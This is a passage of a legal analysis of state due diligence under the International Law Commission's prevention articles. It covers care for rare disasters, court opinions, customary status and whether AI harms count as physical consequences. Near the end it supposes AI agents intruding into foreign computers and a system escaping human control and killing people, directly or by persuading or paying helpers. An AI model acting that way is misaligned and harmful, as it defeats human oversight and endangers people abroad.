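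For rare disasters, a state's conduct is better evidence of diligence than its accident record. Suppose a badly supervised reactor has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year and a well-supervised one has a 1-in-100,000 chance. The badly supervised reactor has a 97% chance of running for 30 years without a disaster, and the well-supervised one has a 99.97% chance. A neighbouring state that looked only at results would almost certainly see no difference.

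### Care in proportion to the hazard

The International Law Commission wrote that the care required is what people generally consider "appropriate and proportional to the degree of risk" in the particular case. Ultra-hazardous activities, such as running a nuclear reactor, need "a much higher standard of care in designing policies" and much more vigorous enforcement. A state therefore needs both a strict safety code for these activities and inspectors who enforce it.

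The Commission also listed factors that affect how much care is due: the size of the operation, its location, any special climate conditions and the materials it uses. It added that the conclusions drawn from these factors must be reasonable. A government is not diligent if it notes that a chemical plant stands on a flood plain but assumes without evidence that the river will not flood.

What counts as reasonable care can change over time, so states must keep up with technology and science. The International Court of Justice held that they must actively seek scientific information to judge the probability and severity of harm. The Court expects states to use readily available technology that would deal with a risk, although whether a particular state can afford it may be crucial. If the technology brings risks of its own, states must use it with prudence and caution.

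For the chemical plant on the border river, this means a permit that was adequate when the state granted it may later become inadequate. If double-walled tanks become cheap and common, the state can't defend single-walled ones by showing that they met the standard twenty years earlier. The company would normally pay for the new tanks, because the Commission expected operators to bear the costs of prevention, while the state pays for its own inspectors and administration.

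### The Alabama arbitration and the means of a state

Governments were already arguing in the nineteenth century about who sets the standard of care. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used against the Union's merchant ships. The United States accused Britain, which was neutral, of failing to prevent this. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, traces the modern concept of due diligence partly to the 1872 arbitration of this dispute, under a treaty that expressly used the term.

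Britain defined due diligence as "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The United States wanted diligence in proportion to "the magnitude of the subject" and to the strength of the state exercising it. The International Law Commission thought the American definition had persuaded the tribunal. The tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend insufficient laws.

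A State of origin cannot excuse poor supervision of a dangerous plant by saying that its own law allows nothing better. The Commission read Article 3 as requiring national legislation that incorporates accepted international standards, which it called a "necessary reference point" for judging a State's measures.

The American definition also took a state's means into account, as the prevention articles do. The Commission expected more from a state with a well-developed economy and highly evolved institutions. But a state cannot use its economic level to escape the obligation, and every government must at least be vigilant and monitor hazardous activities in its territory. In its draft commentary of June 2001, the Commission had asked poor states for "a minimal degree of vigilance". It dropped "minimal degree" from the final text, which slightly weakens any argument that a token effort is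 enough for a poor state.

The International Court of Justice took a similar position in 2025. A state that lacks the resources to obtain and act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. But limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption, and the standard rises as a state develops.

The allowance for poor states is a problem for their neighbours, because radiation from a country with few inspectors is just as harmful. The prevention articles partly address this by requiring the state's permission before an activity begins. A government that cannot afford to supervise a reactor well can still refuse to license it. The Commission described a good government as having "sufficient resources to maintain an adequate administrative apparatus" to control and monitor such activities, which suggests that a state should not authorize what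 it cannot supervise.

### A pulp mill and a reactor near the border

Suppose a government plans a pulp mill and a nuclear reactor, each a few kilometres from the border. The mill will discharge waste water every day and is likely to harm fishing downstream. The reactor will probably never harm anyone abroad, but a major accident could make a foreign city uninhabitable. The Commission did not make this comparison. The table shows how a good government might apply the articles to each project.

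| Measure | Pulp mill | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | limits on what the mill may discharge, with penalties | a licensing law, and a regulator independent of the operator that can shut the plant |
| Choice of site | distance from foreign fisheries and water intakes | also earthquakes, floods and the number of people within reach of a release |
| Assessment | a forecast of how daily discharges spread downstream | an analysis of rare chains of failure, and of the worst release that could cross the border |
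| Inspection | regular sampling of the river and unannounced visits | permanent inspectors, and tests of safety systems that may never have to operate |
| Response to new science | stricter limits if a chemical proves more harmful than expected | periodic review of the whole design, and changes after accidents elsewhere |
| Emergency planning | a warning system for downstream waterworks | evacuation plans and joint exercises with the neighbouring state |
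| Information for the neighbour | measurements of discharges and river quality | safety analyses, reports of near misses and a permanent line for urgent warnings |

The state supervises both projects but does not have to run either. The mill's inspectors can measure the harm they are trying to prevent, so if a filter fails, the next river sample will probably show it. The reactor's inspectors have to look for weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a backup generator that does not start or an alarm that operators have learned to ignore.

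Enforcement also differs. A warning and a deadline may be enough if the mill's operator postpones maintenance on a spare pump. If the reactor's operator does the same with the pump that would cool the core in an emergency, a good government might order a shutdown until the work is done, even though the pump has never been needed.

### Three advisory opinions

International courts have restated several times since 2001 that the care a state owes rises with the risk. In a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that riskier activities call for stricter care. It also held that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", so a government cannot wait for proof before it takes any care. The International Court of Justice agreed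 with the quoted passage in 2025.

In its 2024 climate opinion, the full International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states must set up a national system of legislation, procedures and enforcement, and monitor it to make sure it works. The International Court of Justice quoted these passages a year later. The tribunal's opinion also said that states with more resources must do more.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice held states to a "stringent" standard of care in protecting the climate, mainly because it found that science had established the risk beyond dispute and that the risk was universal and urgent. More generally, the Court wrote that the standard of care depends partly on scientific information about the probability and seriousness of possible harm. Judges must apply the standard objectively, so a government can breach it even if it sincerely believes it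 has done enough.

These opinions are strong authority that care must increase with risk, but they give less guidance on rare disasters. The Chamber's word "riskier" can refer to likelihood, severity or both. Climate change is also nearly the opposite of the case the low-probability clause covers, because serious harm from greenhouse gases is highly probable.

### Does a low probability lower the standard?

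The International Court of Justice wrote in its 2025 climate opinion that the standard of due diligence "will be more demanding" where recognized evidence shows significant harm to be "highly probable". A government might infer from this that a low probability reduces the standard. It could then argue that it owes less care when it licenses a reactor than when it licenses a pulp mill, because the reactor will almost certainly never do any harm.

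The Court described one situation in which the standard is more demanding, but it did not exclude others. In the same paragraph, it mentioned the seriousness of harm alongside its probability. The Court had no reason to discuss unlikely disasters, since nobody seriously doubted that climate change would do harm.

The International Law Commission's definition of an ultra-hazardous activity covers activities whose danger is expected to materialize only rarely, and the Commission still required much more care for them. It also said that the duty of care increases with the degree of "inadmissible harm". A government therefore may not take less care over a reactor just because an accident is unlikely.

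It is harder to explain why the reactor should require *more* care than the mill. Suppose the mill, like activity A in the earlier comparison, has a 50% yearly chance of causing $20 million in damage, and the reactor, like activity B, has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing 100,000 people. If each death is valued at $10 million, both have an expected loss of $10 million a year. Halving the probability would be worth $5 million a year at either plant, so a government that looked only at expected losses would spend the same on each.

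A reactor accident is unlikely largely because of the precautions already in place. If the government cut back those precautions because an accident was unlikely, an accident would become more likely. The care required should therefore depend on how dangerous the activity would be without good supervision. The Commission's statement that care is proportional to "the degree of hazard involved" fits this reading, although the Commission did not define "hazard".

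A government can also correct its mistakes at the mill over time, because the damage is frequent and limited. At the reactor, the first clear evidence of a mistake may be the disaster itself. Money can compensate for much of the damage to a fishery, but not for the deaths of 100,000 people. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 may also be wrong, in which case only extra precautions would protect the neighbouring state.

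Probability still affects how much a government must do. Suppose new safety systems reduce the reactor's accident probability to 1 in 10 million a year. The expected toll is then 0.01 deaths a year, and halving it again would be worth only $50,000 a year on the same assumptions. A government could reasonably refuse to require another system costing $20 million a year, since the Commission asked for proportional measures. But it would have to keep the existing systems in working order, because the probability stays low only while they work.

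So if two activities are equally likely to cause harm, the standard is higher for the one whose harm would be more severe. A lower probability of the same harm weakens the case for additional precautions but does not justify removing the precautions that keep the probability low. If the possible harm is human extinction, the case for more precautions can be strong even when the probability is tiny. Activity D has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing everyone, and halving that chance would be worth $40 million a year at the same value per death.

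### Who must prove that the state was diligent

Most of the evidence needed to judge a state's diligence is in that state's own files. A neighbouring state may know that a reactor's safety record looks poor, but it will not usually have the inspection reports or the minutes of the meeting where the regulator decided to extend the licence.

In its June 2001 draft commentary on Article 3, the International Law Commission proposed that a State of origin required to prove its compliance would carry "a greater degree of burden of proof" than the states that complained. The final commentary omits this sentence without explanation. The draft is therefore evidence that the Commission considered a heavier burden for the State of origin, but not that the prevention articles impose one.

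Other provisions reduce the neighbour's difficulty. The State of origin must hand over the technical information behind its assessment. If it denies that there is a risk, Article 11 requires it to give documented reasons. A government that keeps no records would struggle to meet either requirement.

Mayer (2026) notes in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* that, under the ICJ's climate opinion, a state that stays outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way bears "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet its customary obligations. The Court did not extend this rule to nuclear safety, but a neighbour might argue by analogy that a government that rejects the usual nuclear safety treaties should have to prove that its own system is as good.

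### Weighing benefits against risk

When the states concerned consult about preventive measures, Article 9 tells them to look for an equitable balance of interests, and Article 10 lists what they should weigh:

- the degree of risk, and whether anyone can prevent, reduce or repair the harm;
- the activity's social, economic and technical advantages for the State of origin, compared with the potential harm to its neighbour;
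- the risk to the environment, and whether anyone can prevent the damage or restore what it destroys;
- how far each side is willing to contribute to the costs of prevention;
- whether the activity would remain economically viable, and whether the operator could move it, carry it out differently or replace it;
- the standards that the neighbour applies to similar activities, and those that apply elsewhere.

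The International Law Commission gave none of these factors priority. It cited a 1927 German judgment in a dispute over the Danube's waters, in which the court compared the advantage to one state with the injury to the other.

Critics can object that this allows a State to endanger its neighbours if it benefits enough itself. A reactor might bring the State of origin $200 million a year in benefits, while its expected harm abroad is one death a year, valued at $10 million. The benefits are then twenty times greater than the harm, but the people who would die in an accident receive none of them. The Commission also wrote that preventive measures should not cost so much that they make the activity unviable, so an unprofitable plant might seem to need fewer precautions than a profitable one.

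Article 10 is best read as guiding consultations about measures, without replacing the duty in Article 3. The Commission made this point about cost-sharing when it said that a neighbour may offer money for protection beyond what the State of origin must provide, but that the offer should not detract from what that State already owes. The same reasoning applies to profits, so a government must still enact and enforce good safety laws however valuable the reactor is.

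Article 10 can also count heavily against a dangerous project. Because the states must consider whether the harm could be repaired, a possible accident that would kill 100,000 people weighs more than one that would cause property damage of equal monetary value. The states must also consider alternatives, so if the operator could build the reactor farther from the border at moderate extra cost, the plant's profitability is a poor argument for the original site.

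These replies do not fully answer the objection. The Commission described Article 3 as complementary to Articles 9 and 10, together forming a "harmonious ensemble", so a State of origin can argue that the balance of interests helps decide which measures are "appropriate". Among the factors the States must consider, one refers to the "degree of risk" and another to the "potential harm", but the text does not specify how to weigh them when a disaster is improbable. Hardly any reactor would pass if the States ignored probability when they looked at potential harm, and hardly any profitable reactor would fail if they considered only expected harm.

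### The objection that the standard is too vague

An official deciding whether to license a reactor may get little help from being told to act as a good government would. After an accident, investigators can usually point to a precaution that would have prevented it, but the official has to choose beforehand from what may be hundreds of precautions, on a limited budget.

Mayer finds that the ICJ did not clearly indicate a concrete method for deciding whether a state has complied with its duty to prevent climate harm. Ridings similarly objects that neither the ICJ nor the law of the sea tribunal explained what a "stringent" standard requires beyond an ordinary one. She also recalls that the flexibility of due diligence led some to regard it as "soft law", which left states to decide for themselves what to do.

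Mayer reads the climate opinion as suggesting that a court could consider, for example, whether a state has set targets, adopted policies consistent with them and required environmental assessments. A state that repeatedly failed to take the expected steps would be presumed not to be diligent unless it could show otherwise. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach when it found "critical lacunae" in Switzerland's climate policy and concluded that, overall, the country had not met its obligation.

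This method would work well for much of what the prevention articles require. A court or fact-finding commission can easily check whether a government assessed a reactor's effects across the border, notified its neighbour and inspected the plant. An official can check the same things in advance. International technical standards make the list of signs longer and more precise.

The method is weaker when a government has taken every expected step and the dispute is about whether it should have done more. Two competent regulators could disagree about whether a reactor needs a second emergency cooling system, and a list of signs would not show which was right. Technologies with no established safety standards, including frontier AI, present a similar difficulty.

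Vagueness also has advantages. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, argues that flexibility lets courts judge compliance in light of the actual circumstances and helps close gaps where the rules are open-ended. With a fixed list of precautions, officials would know exactly what to do, but a government could still comply by following the list after new research had shown it to be inadequate.

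### The Commission's new work on due diligence

The International Law Commission is now studying due diligence across the whole of international law. It added the topic to its programme in May 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur, as its *Due diligence in international law* records. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviews material from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies questions for later work. It is an introductory survey, so it does not yet offer states a new rule on how much care a given risk requires.

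In a September 2025 talk to legal advisers of the Council of Europe, Ridings described due diligence as a variable concept that depends on the circumstances, including the risk of harm and the urgency involved. She left open whether it is only a standard for judging how states carry out other obligations, or also an obligation in its own right.

Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, said in the July 2026 debate on the report that several states had argued before the ICJ for a broader duty of due diligence that would not require the harm to be significant. If that view prevailed, a state might owe some care even over dangers outside Article 2(a), and the definition of risk, including its low-probability clause, would matter mainly for the specific duties of assessment, notification and consultation. Oyarzábal suggested a way to keep the existing threshold, in which the principle of prevention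 would determine which risks trigger a state's obligation and due diligence would be the standard for judging whether the state had met it.

He also called for a closer study of what a state "ought to have known", since better technology raises what others can expect it to know. For rare disasters, this could matter as much as any formula for how much care the state must take. A government with advanced laboratories and safety analysts has less excuse for overlooking a small chance of catastrophe than one without them.

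The Commission has no settled method for turning practice in different fields into one general standard. Oyarzábal warned against simply taking environmental law as the model, although it has the most detailed practice. He recalled that the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had stopped its own study of due diligence because it lacked a workable method. He wanted the Commission to give states and courts clear guidance on the threshold of acceptable conduct without making the framework so rigid that it stalled cooperation.

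## Whether the low-probability clause binds states

Article 2(a) does not bind states by itself, because the prevention articles are not a treaty. A government that plans a reactor near a border may therefore admit that an accident there would be a disaster and still deny that it owes its neighbour anything under the article. The neighbour would have to rely on customary international law, which requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law. Courts have long recognized a customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders, but whether this duty covers unlikely disasters is less certain, because little of the evidence concerns them.

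### The General Assembly since 2001

The Commission recommended in 2001 that governments turn the articles into a convention, but the General Assembly only took note of them. In 2007 the Assembly annexed the articles to a resolution and commended them to governments, without prejudice to any future action. Neither step creates a legal obligation. The UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 74th session* records that the Assembly then returned to the subject every three years, and that 11 delegations spoke about it in the 2016 session.

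The most recent debate took place in the Sixth Committee on 19 October 2022. As the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 18th meeting* (2023) shows, governments disagreed about what to do with the articles:

| Preferred course | States |
|---|---|
| A binding convention, now or eventually | Egypt, El Salvador, Mexico, Portugal, Sierra Leone (Micronesia was open to one) |
| Keep the articles in their present, non-binding form | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Türkiye, United States |
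| Further work on the text or its form | Algeria, Cameroon, Chile, Iran, Malaysia, Netherlands, Russia |

El Salvador wanted a convention for legal certainty. The United States preferred to treat the articles as "non-binding standards to guide the conduct and practice of States". New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, saw little to gain from a convention because courts and governments already used the articles. Sierra Leone objected to leaving such texts to develop through court decisions, saying this would lead to "circularity and inertia".

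These preferences are weak evidence of what states accept as custom, because a state can oppose a convention and still accept that some of the rules already bind it. Egypt called the duty to take all appropriate measures against significant transboundary harm an established customary rule. Chile, Micronesia and the Alliance of Small Island States said that the articles partly reflect customary law. Iran considered them mostly proposals for new law. Algeria said the articles could impose no obligations until they became the basis of a binding agreement, although it also referred to "established and widely accepted customary laws" on the subject.

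None of the speakers mentioned a low probability of disastrous harm. Cameroon came closest when it complained that "risk", "harm", "probability" and "significant" were subjective criteria and asked for a clearer Article 2(a). It worried that "significant" might exclude harm from chemical, biological or radiological hazards, which it wanted states to prevent, and it did not object to covering improbable dangers. The debate therefore provides some evidence that states accept the general duty but almost none about the low-probability clause.

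The Sixth Committee then adopted a draft resolution without a vote. The text, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), again commends the articles to governments and invites more comments on a possible convention. It schedules the next discussion for the session that opens in September 2027, five years after the previous discussion instead of the usual three.

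### The customary duty to prevent harm

In its 2010 judgment on the Uruguayan pulp mills, the ICJ called the principle of prevention a customary rule based on the due diligence that every state owes in its own territory. The court applied the same duty in the San Juan River cases of 2015 and confirmed it in its 2025 climate opinion, so states can no longer credibly deny that the duty exists.

Judges have disagreed about how much detail custom adds to the duty to prevent transboundary harm. In her separate opinion, Donoghue (2015) accepted that a state must exercise due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm abroad. But she was not confident that state practice supported a separate rule requiring an environmental impact assessment, and she rejected the court's specific rules on notification and consultation. Those rules resembled Articles 8 and 9 of the prevention articles, whose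 value as evidence of custom, she warned, "must not be overstated".

Donoghue objected partly to how the court had obtained its evidence. Costa Rica and Nicaragua each accused the other of breaching the same duties, so neither had any incentive to mention state practice that cast doubt on those duties. They cited treaties and judgments instead of showing what governments do, and she thought the court was badly placed to survey national laws itself.

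Dugard (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, had little doubt that customary international law requires an assessment wherever there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. He cited several multilateral treaties and the Commission's finding that some 70 developing countries had legislation on the subject. In practice, his view differs less from Donoghue's than it appears to, because she thought a state would be "hard pressed to explain" starting a risky project without an assessment.

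Both views would require the government to take care with the reactor near the border. They differ on whether the neighbouring state could insist on particular steps, such as notification after the assessment. But both apply only if the reactor poses a risk, and the court has stated the customary rule without specifying how likely the harm must be.

### How the court looked for a risk

In the pulp mills case, the ICJ required states to assess beforehand any industrial project that risked "a significant adverse impact" across a border. It did not explain how probable the impact had to be. The question hardly arose, because Argentina mainly complained about what the mills would discharge into the river in normal operation.

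The court went further in 2015. It held that before starting an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment, a state must objectively evaluate all the relevant circumstances to find out whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. The state must carry out a full assessment only if there is such a risk.

Costa Rica had built a road nearly 160 kilometres long, about 108 of them beside the San Juan River. The court considered the geography of the river basin, how close the road came to the river, and a protected Nicaraguan wetland nearby, which it said "heightens the risk of significant damage" because such a place is particularly sensitive. It found that the road posed a risk and that Costa Rica had not shown that it made even a preliminary assessment before building it. Nicaragua's failure to prove significant harm did not excuse this omission.

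Dugard inferred from this reasoning that the duty to assess depends on risk, not on the likelihood of harm. If so, a state could not skip the assessment just because an accident was improbable, which would support the low-probability clause. But the inference goes too far if it means likelihood is irrelevant, because the court treated probability as a component of risk in its 2025 opinion.

The court dealt much more briefly with Nicaragua's plan to dredge the river. It noted Nicaragua's 2006 study of the effects on its own environment, referred to the experts' reports and testimony, and concluded that the programme had posed no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica. Dugard, whom Costa Rica had chosen as its judge for the case, dissented on this point, observing that Nicaragua's study had not covered effects across the border. In 2011, experts working under the Ramsar Convention, a treaty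 on wetlands, had reported that changes to the river's flow would affect both countries' wetlands and should be studied first.

He also suspected that the court had judged the 2006 plan by its results in 2015, after Nicaragua had reduced the dredging. The court's short reasoning does not make clear whether his suspicion was right. He conceded that the risk to Costa Rica's wetland was less obvious than the risk from the road, but he thought it still called for an assessment.

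The mistake Dugard alleged would be especially damaging to the prevention of rare disasters, since even a dangerous reactor will probably run for years without one. Brunnée explains in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that the court's earlier judgments had seemed to make a breach depend on actual harm, but that the 2025 opinion made clear that a state can breach its duty of prevention whether or not harm follows.

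Bhandari (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, quoted the Commission's combined-effect test and said the commentary brought some clarity to an idea of risk that was otherwise "quite vague". This shows that one judge found the test useful, but he was writing only for himself. Donoghue expressly left ultra-hazardous activities out of her analysis because the cases did not involve any, so neither her doubts about specific duties nor her support for the general one can simply be applied to reactors.

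### The 2006 principles on compensation

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), which deal with compensation, cover the same activities as the prevention articles, and their commentary repeats both halves of the definition almost word for word.

The principles start from the fact that accidents can happen even when a state has done everything the prevention articles require. Victims should then receive prompt and adequate compensation, normally from the operator and without having to prove fault. This partly answers Shi's 1988 complaint that the victims of an improbable disaster might have no claim. If a well-supervised reactor contaminated a foreign city, the state might have breached no duty of prevention, but the operator should still compensate the victims.

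The principles add little evidence that the clause is customary law. The International Law Commission drafted them as a non-binding declaration and wrote that it "did not attempt to identify" which parts of them were already customary law. It also took the definition from its own earlier work, so the repetition does not show that governments accepted it.

A footnote in the commentary is more helpful to a neighbouring state. It quotes the textbook writers Patricia Birnie and Alan Boyle, who found ample authority in treaties, case law and state practice for treating provisions of the prevention articles as existing law. They called those provisions "the minimum standard required of States when managing transboundary risks". However, the quotation is shortened, and it is unclear from it whether they meant the definition of risk as well as the duty to prevent harm.

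### Reactor accidents under the Espoo Convention

The 1991 Espoo Convention requires its parties to assess and notify one another about listed projects, including nuclear power stations, that are "likely" to have a significant adverse impact across a border. Read literally, "likely" could exclude a severe reactor accident. Austria and the United Kingdom, both parties, disagreed about this at Hinkley Point C. Austria's environment agency wanted Britain to assess such accidents, which Britain's assessment had left out. Austria's position is some evidence, from a government body rather than a scholar, that a state expects its neighbours to study improbable disasters, but the disagreement does not show a shared practice. Parties may also do things under a treaty that they do not think custom requires. Donoghue cautioned against drawing broad conclusions about custom from Espoo in particular,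 since its members are mostly European.

### The Institute's resolution of August 2025

The closest recent restatement of the clause comes from the Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International), a learned society. Its members are scholars, judges and practitioners who elect one another and do not represent governments. Its resolutions can influence courts, but it has no power to make law.

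At its session in Rabat, the Institute of International Law adopted rules on preventing harm to the environment of areas beyond national jurisdiction, which the prevention articles do not protect. If a state licensed a deep seabed mine that had a small chance of destroying marine life across a large part of the ocean floor, the articles' 2001 definition would not cover the danger unless it threatened another state's people, property or environment. The Institute's definition would cover it, because it includes "a low probability of disastrous impacts" on such areas.

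The resolution also mentions long-term impacts, which the 2001 definition does not. Damage from the mine might appear only after decades, as species failed to recover, but the mine's owner could not argue that such distant harm did not count. The resolution does not specify how far ahead a state must look.

Several of the duties go further than those in the prevention articles:

- A state must assess a proposed activity when there are "plausible indications" that it may cause harm. This is closer to the broad reading of risk than to the strict one.
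- If the assessment shows a risk, the state must notify all other states. Under the prevention articles it notifies only those likely to be affected.
- Where harm may be serious or irreversible, due diligence includes appropriate precautionary measures.
- The duties are owed to the international community as a whole, so any state can hold the mine's government responsible for a breach, even if it has suffered no damage itself.

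The resolution protects only the environment, so in this respect it is narrower than the 2001 definition, which also covers persons and property. For example, the deaths of a ship's crew on the high seas would not count as harm under the resolution.

The Institute of International Law presented these rules as obligations "under general international law", but in the preamble it stressed the need for both "clarification and progressive development". It did not say which rules already existed and which were new. In *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, their earlier interim report as the Institute's rapporteurs, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) considered the general duty to protect these areas well established, but found "little concrete State practice" behind it apart from abstract endorsements in resolutions and treaty preambles.

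Some parts of the Institute's resolution have stronger support than its wording on improbable disasters. Brunnée notes that a month before the resolution, the ICJ affirmed for the first time that duties to prevent environmental harm beyond national jurisdiction are owed to all states. The court did not use the Institute's wording on improbable disasters.

The resolution is also not fully independent of the Commission's work. The members who prepared it included Rao, who had been special rapporteur for the prevention articles, and Mahiou, who had defended risk as the basis of the draft in 1988. Their experience is a good reason to take the text seriously, but their agreement with a definition that one of them helped finish is weak evidence that governments accept it.

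### Improbable disasters and the general rule

The argument against treating the clause as customary law is that almost no state practice directly supports it. The International Court of Justice's leading judgments concerned pulp mills, a road and dredging, and its climate opinion concerned harm that is highly probable. The 2006 principles and the Institute's resolution both take their wording from the 2001 articles, so the three texts amount to one proposal that lawyers have repeated. Governments do regulate reactors strictly to prevent rare accidents, but they have reason to do so to protect their own people, so the practice does not show that they believe they owe it to their neighbours.

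This would be decisive if the clause were a separate rule that needed its own state practice. But a neighbouring state can reply that the clause only explains what "risk" means in a rule that everyone accepts. Nobody demands state practice for each chemical before applying the duty of prevention to a polluted river. If custom requires care wherever there is a risk of significant harm, and risk depends on both probability and severity, then a grave enough disaster can be a risk even when it is unlikely. Otherwise, a government could build a reactor beside a foreign city and owe that city no care, provided an accident was improbable.

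The reply is convincing for dangers like the reactor, where experts agree on what could go wrong and the possible harm is enormous. Custom probably requires due diligence there, although no judgment discussed here has held a state in breach over an improbable disaster. The argument weakens as the probability falls. At a probability of one in a billion a year, the neighbour needs to know how severe a harm must be to make up for its improbability, and custom is no more precise about that than the Commission's commentary. The neighbour would therefore do better to base its claim on the customary duty of prevention, citing Article 2(a) as evidence of what "risk" means, than to argue that the article itself is binding.

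## Whether harm from AI counts as a physical consequence

A danger can satisfy Article 2(a) and still fall outside the prevention articles, because Article 1 also requires the activity to cause the harm through its physical consequences. Chemical plants and reactors clearly meet this condition. The condition matters much more for AI, because a computer program contains no poison or explosive, and many of the harms people fear from AI would happen only if someone chose to cause them.

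### Why the Commission required a physical link

The International Law Commission wanted to keep its subject to a manageable size, so it agreed to exclude harm from state policies "in monetary, socio-economic or similar fields". It thought a physical requirement was the most effective way to do so. If a central bank raises interest rates, for example, investors might move their money there and thousands of people in a neighbouring country might lose their jobs. Economists can measure this cross-border harm, but if the prevention articles covered it, governments would have to consult their neighbours about ordinary economic policy. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) gives the same explanation for the physical requirement, which therefore predates the decision to deal with prevention separately.

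*The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer, 2024) quotes comments from 2000 in which the Netherlands accepted the need for manageable articles but doubted whether "physical" was broad enough. The Commission kept the word the following year, which suggests that it knew non-physical harm would be excluded.

Under the commentary, the harm must arise from the very nature of the activity, "in response to a natural law". The activity must also have "a physical quality" that produces the harm without "an intervening policy decision".

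The Commission's example was a stockpile of weapons. Storing missiles does not mean that anyone will fire them, so a neighbour that fears an attack cannot invoke the articles. But the articles do cover the danger that the explosives could catch fire and destroy a town across the border without anyone deciding to use them. Lawyers therefore have to trace each harm from the stockpile separately.

The physical consequence requirement concerns how the harm comes about, not what kind of harm it is. The Commission wrote of physical consequences "which, in turn, result in significant harm". If solvent in a river forces a brewery downstream to close, the brewery's financial losses count because polluted water caused them.

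### Five kinds of harm

Suppose a company trains and runs a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, in a data centre in its home state. Customers use the model to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The table shows five ways this could harm people in other states.

| Harm abroad | Physical links | Links that depend on a human choice |
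|---|---|---|
| An AI system disables a power grid | signals reach the control equipment, switches open, and hospitals lose power | none if the system malfunctions; an order if someone directs the attack |
| AI agents intrude into computers | signals alter, erase or copy stored data | the task someone gave the agents, and any later use of the copied data |
| A person uses the model to make a pathogen | infection spreads from one body to another | the decisions to make the pathogen and to release it |
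| A system escapes human control and kills | the machinery or other means that cause the deaths | the decision to build and run the system, and the acts of anyone it induces to help |
| Mass unemployment or election manipulation | hardly any | employers' decisions to dismiss staff, and voters' decisions at the polls |

### Whether software has a physical quality

Stockpiled explosives are dangerous because of what they are made of, but a program that is dangerous on one computer may be harmless on another with no connection to anything else. A State of origin could therefore argue that the danger comes from what the program's instructions mean and from the foreign equipment that carries them out, not from any physical quality of the activity in its territory. Kreuzer records that Guyana took a comparable position on a different question, the prohibition on the use of force, doubting that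 a cyber operation alone could amount to force because it involves no "physical weaponry".

A neighbouring state can reply that the activity is running the program, not the program itself. Computers run it by drawing current and sending signals through cables, and the switches in a power station respond to those signals according to natural laws. If a faulty program opened the gates of a dam and flooded the country downstream, the flood would clearly be a physical consequence. An AI system that shuts down a foreign grid causes harm through a longer chain of physical events. The Commission did not require the chain to be short, and it cited people's growing ability to trace "several intermediate links" between cause and harm as a reason to demand prevention. It also abandoned Barboza's 1989 wording, which had tied risk to the physical properties of "things".

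If an electrical signal were enough to make a consequence physical, the requirement would exclude almost nothing, since a central bank also announces its interest rate through electrical signals. A sensible test is whether the signal causes harm through machines or through people's decisions. When the grid fails, machines respond to the signal and a patient's ventilator stops, whereas a higher interest rate takes effect because people read the news and decide to move their money. The Commission did not formulate this test, but the test is consistent with its exclusion of economic policies and its inclusion of the exploding stockpile.

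Under that test, the grid failure is a physical consequence, at least if the system malfunctions, and the financial losses from the blackout count too.

Computer intrusions are harder to classify. Kreuzer distinguishes cyber operations that destroy something physical, those that stop a system from working, and those that only breach its confidentiality. If an agent erases a hospital's records and doctors can't treat their patients, the harm results from a change to a machine, and the case resembles that of the grid. If the agent only copies the records, the hospital's computers still work, and further harm depends largely on what someone does with the information.

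Older rules on radio offer some support for including operations that cause no physical damage. Kreuzer cites a 1995 survey by the UN Secretariat which assumed that the Commission's draft might extend to non-physical harm and gave examples from broadcasting. A 1927 convention had already required states to operate radio stations, as far as possible, without interfering with other countries' communications. A jammed receiver, like a hospital computer without its data, is undamaged but useless. But the survey came before the Commission settled its explanation of the physical link, so it is better evidence of what the rule might have covered than of what it does cover.

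If an AI system escapes human control and uses machines to kill people, the harm meets the requirement of a physical consequence. A State of origin would have a weak objection if it argued that the system's own choice of action is an "intervening" decision. The Commission was excluding policy decisions, and no person or government makes one when a system departs from its instructions. The escape is closer to the accidental explosion of the stockpile than to the firing of the missiles. If the objection succeeded, a State would also owe its neighbours less care as its companies' systems became more autonomous. The requirement is less clearly met if the system kills by persuading or paying people to act for it, because those people make their own choices.

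Mass unemployment falls outside the articles on any reading. A company that replaces its staff with software is not carrying out one of the "State policies" the Commission referred to, but the harm is still excluded because the jobs disappear when employers find the software cheaper, and nothing physical crosses the border. Election manipulation falls outside them for the same reason if the AI system works by persuading voters. If agents instead altered the count in a foreign voting machine, the case would belong with the intrusions.

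### Whether a private misuser breaks the chain

The pathogen would do the most obviously physical harm of the five, yet it fits the articles badly. A State of origin can compare the model to the stockpiled missiles, since neither does harm until somebody decides to use it. The State's argument is even stronger for the model, because a missile is explosive, whereas the model supplies only knowledge, as a textbook might, and the infectious property belongs to the pathogen that the misuser makes.

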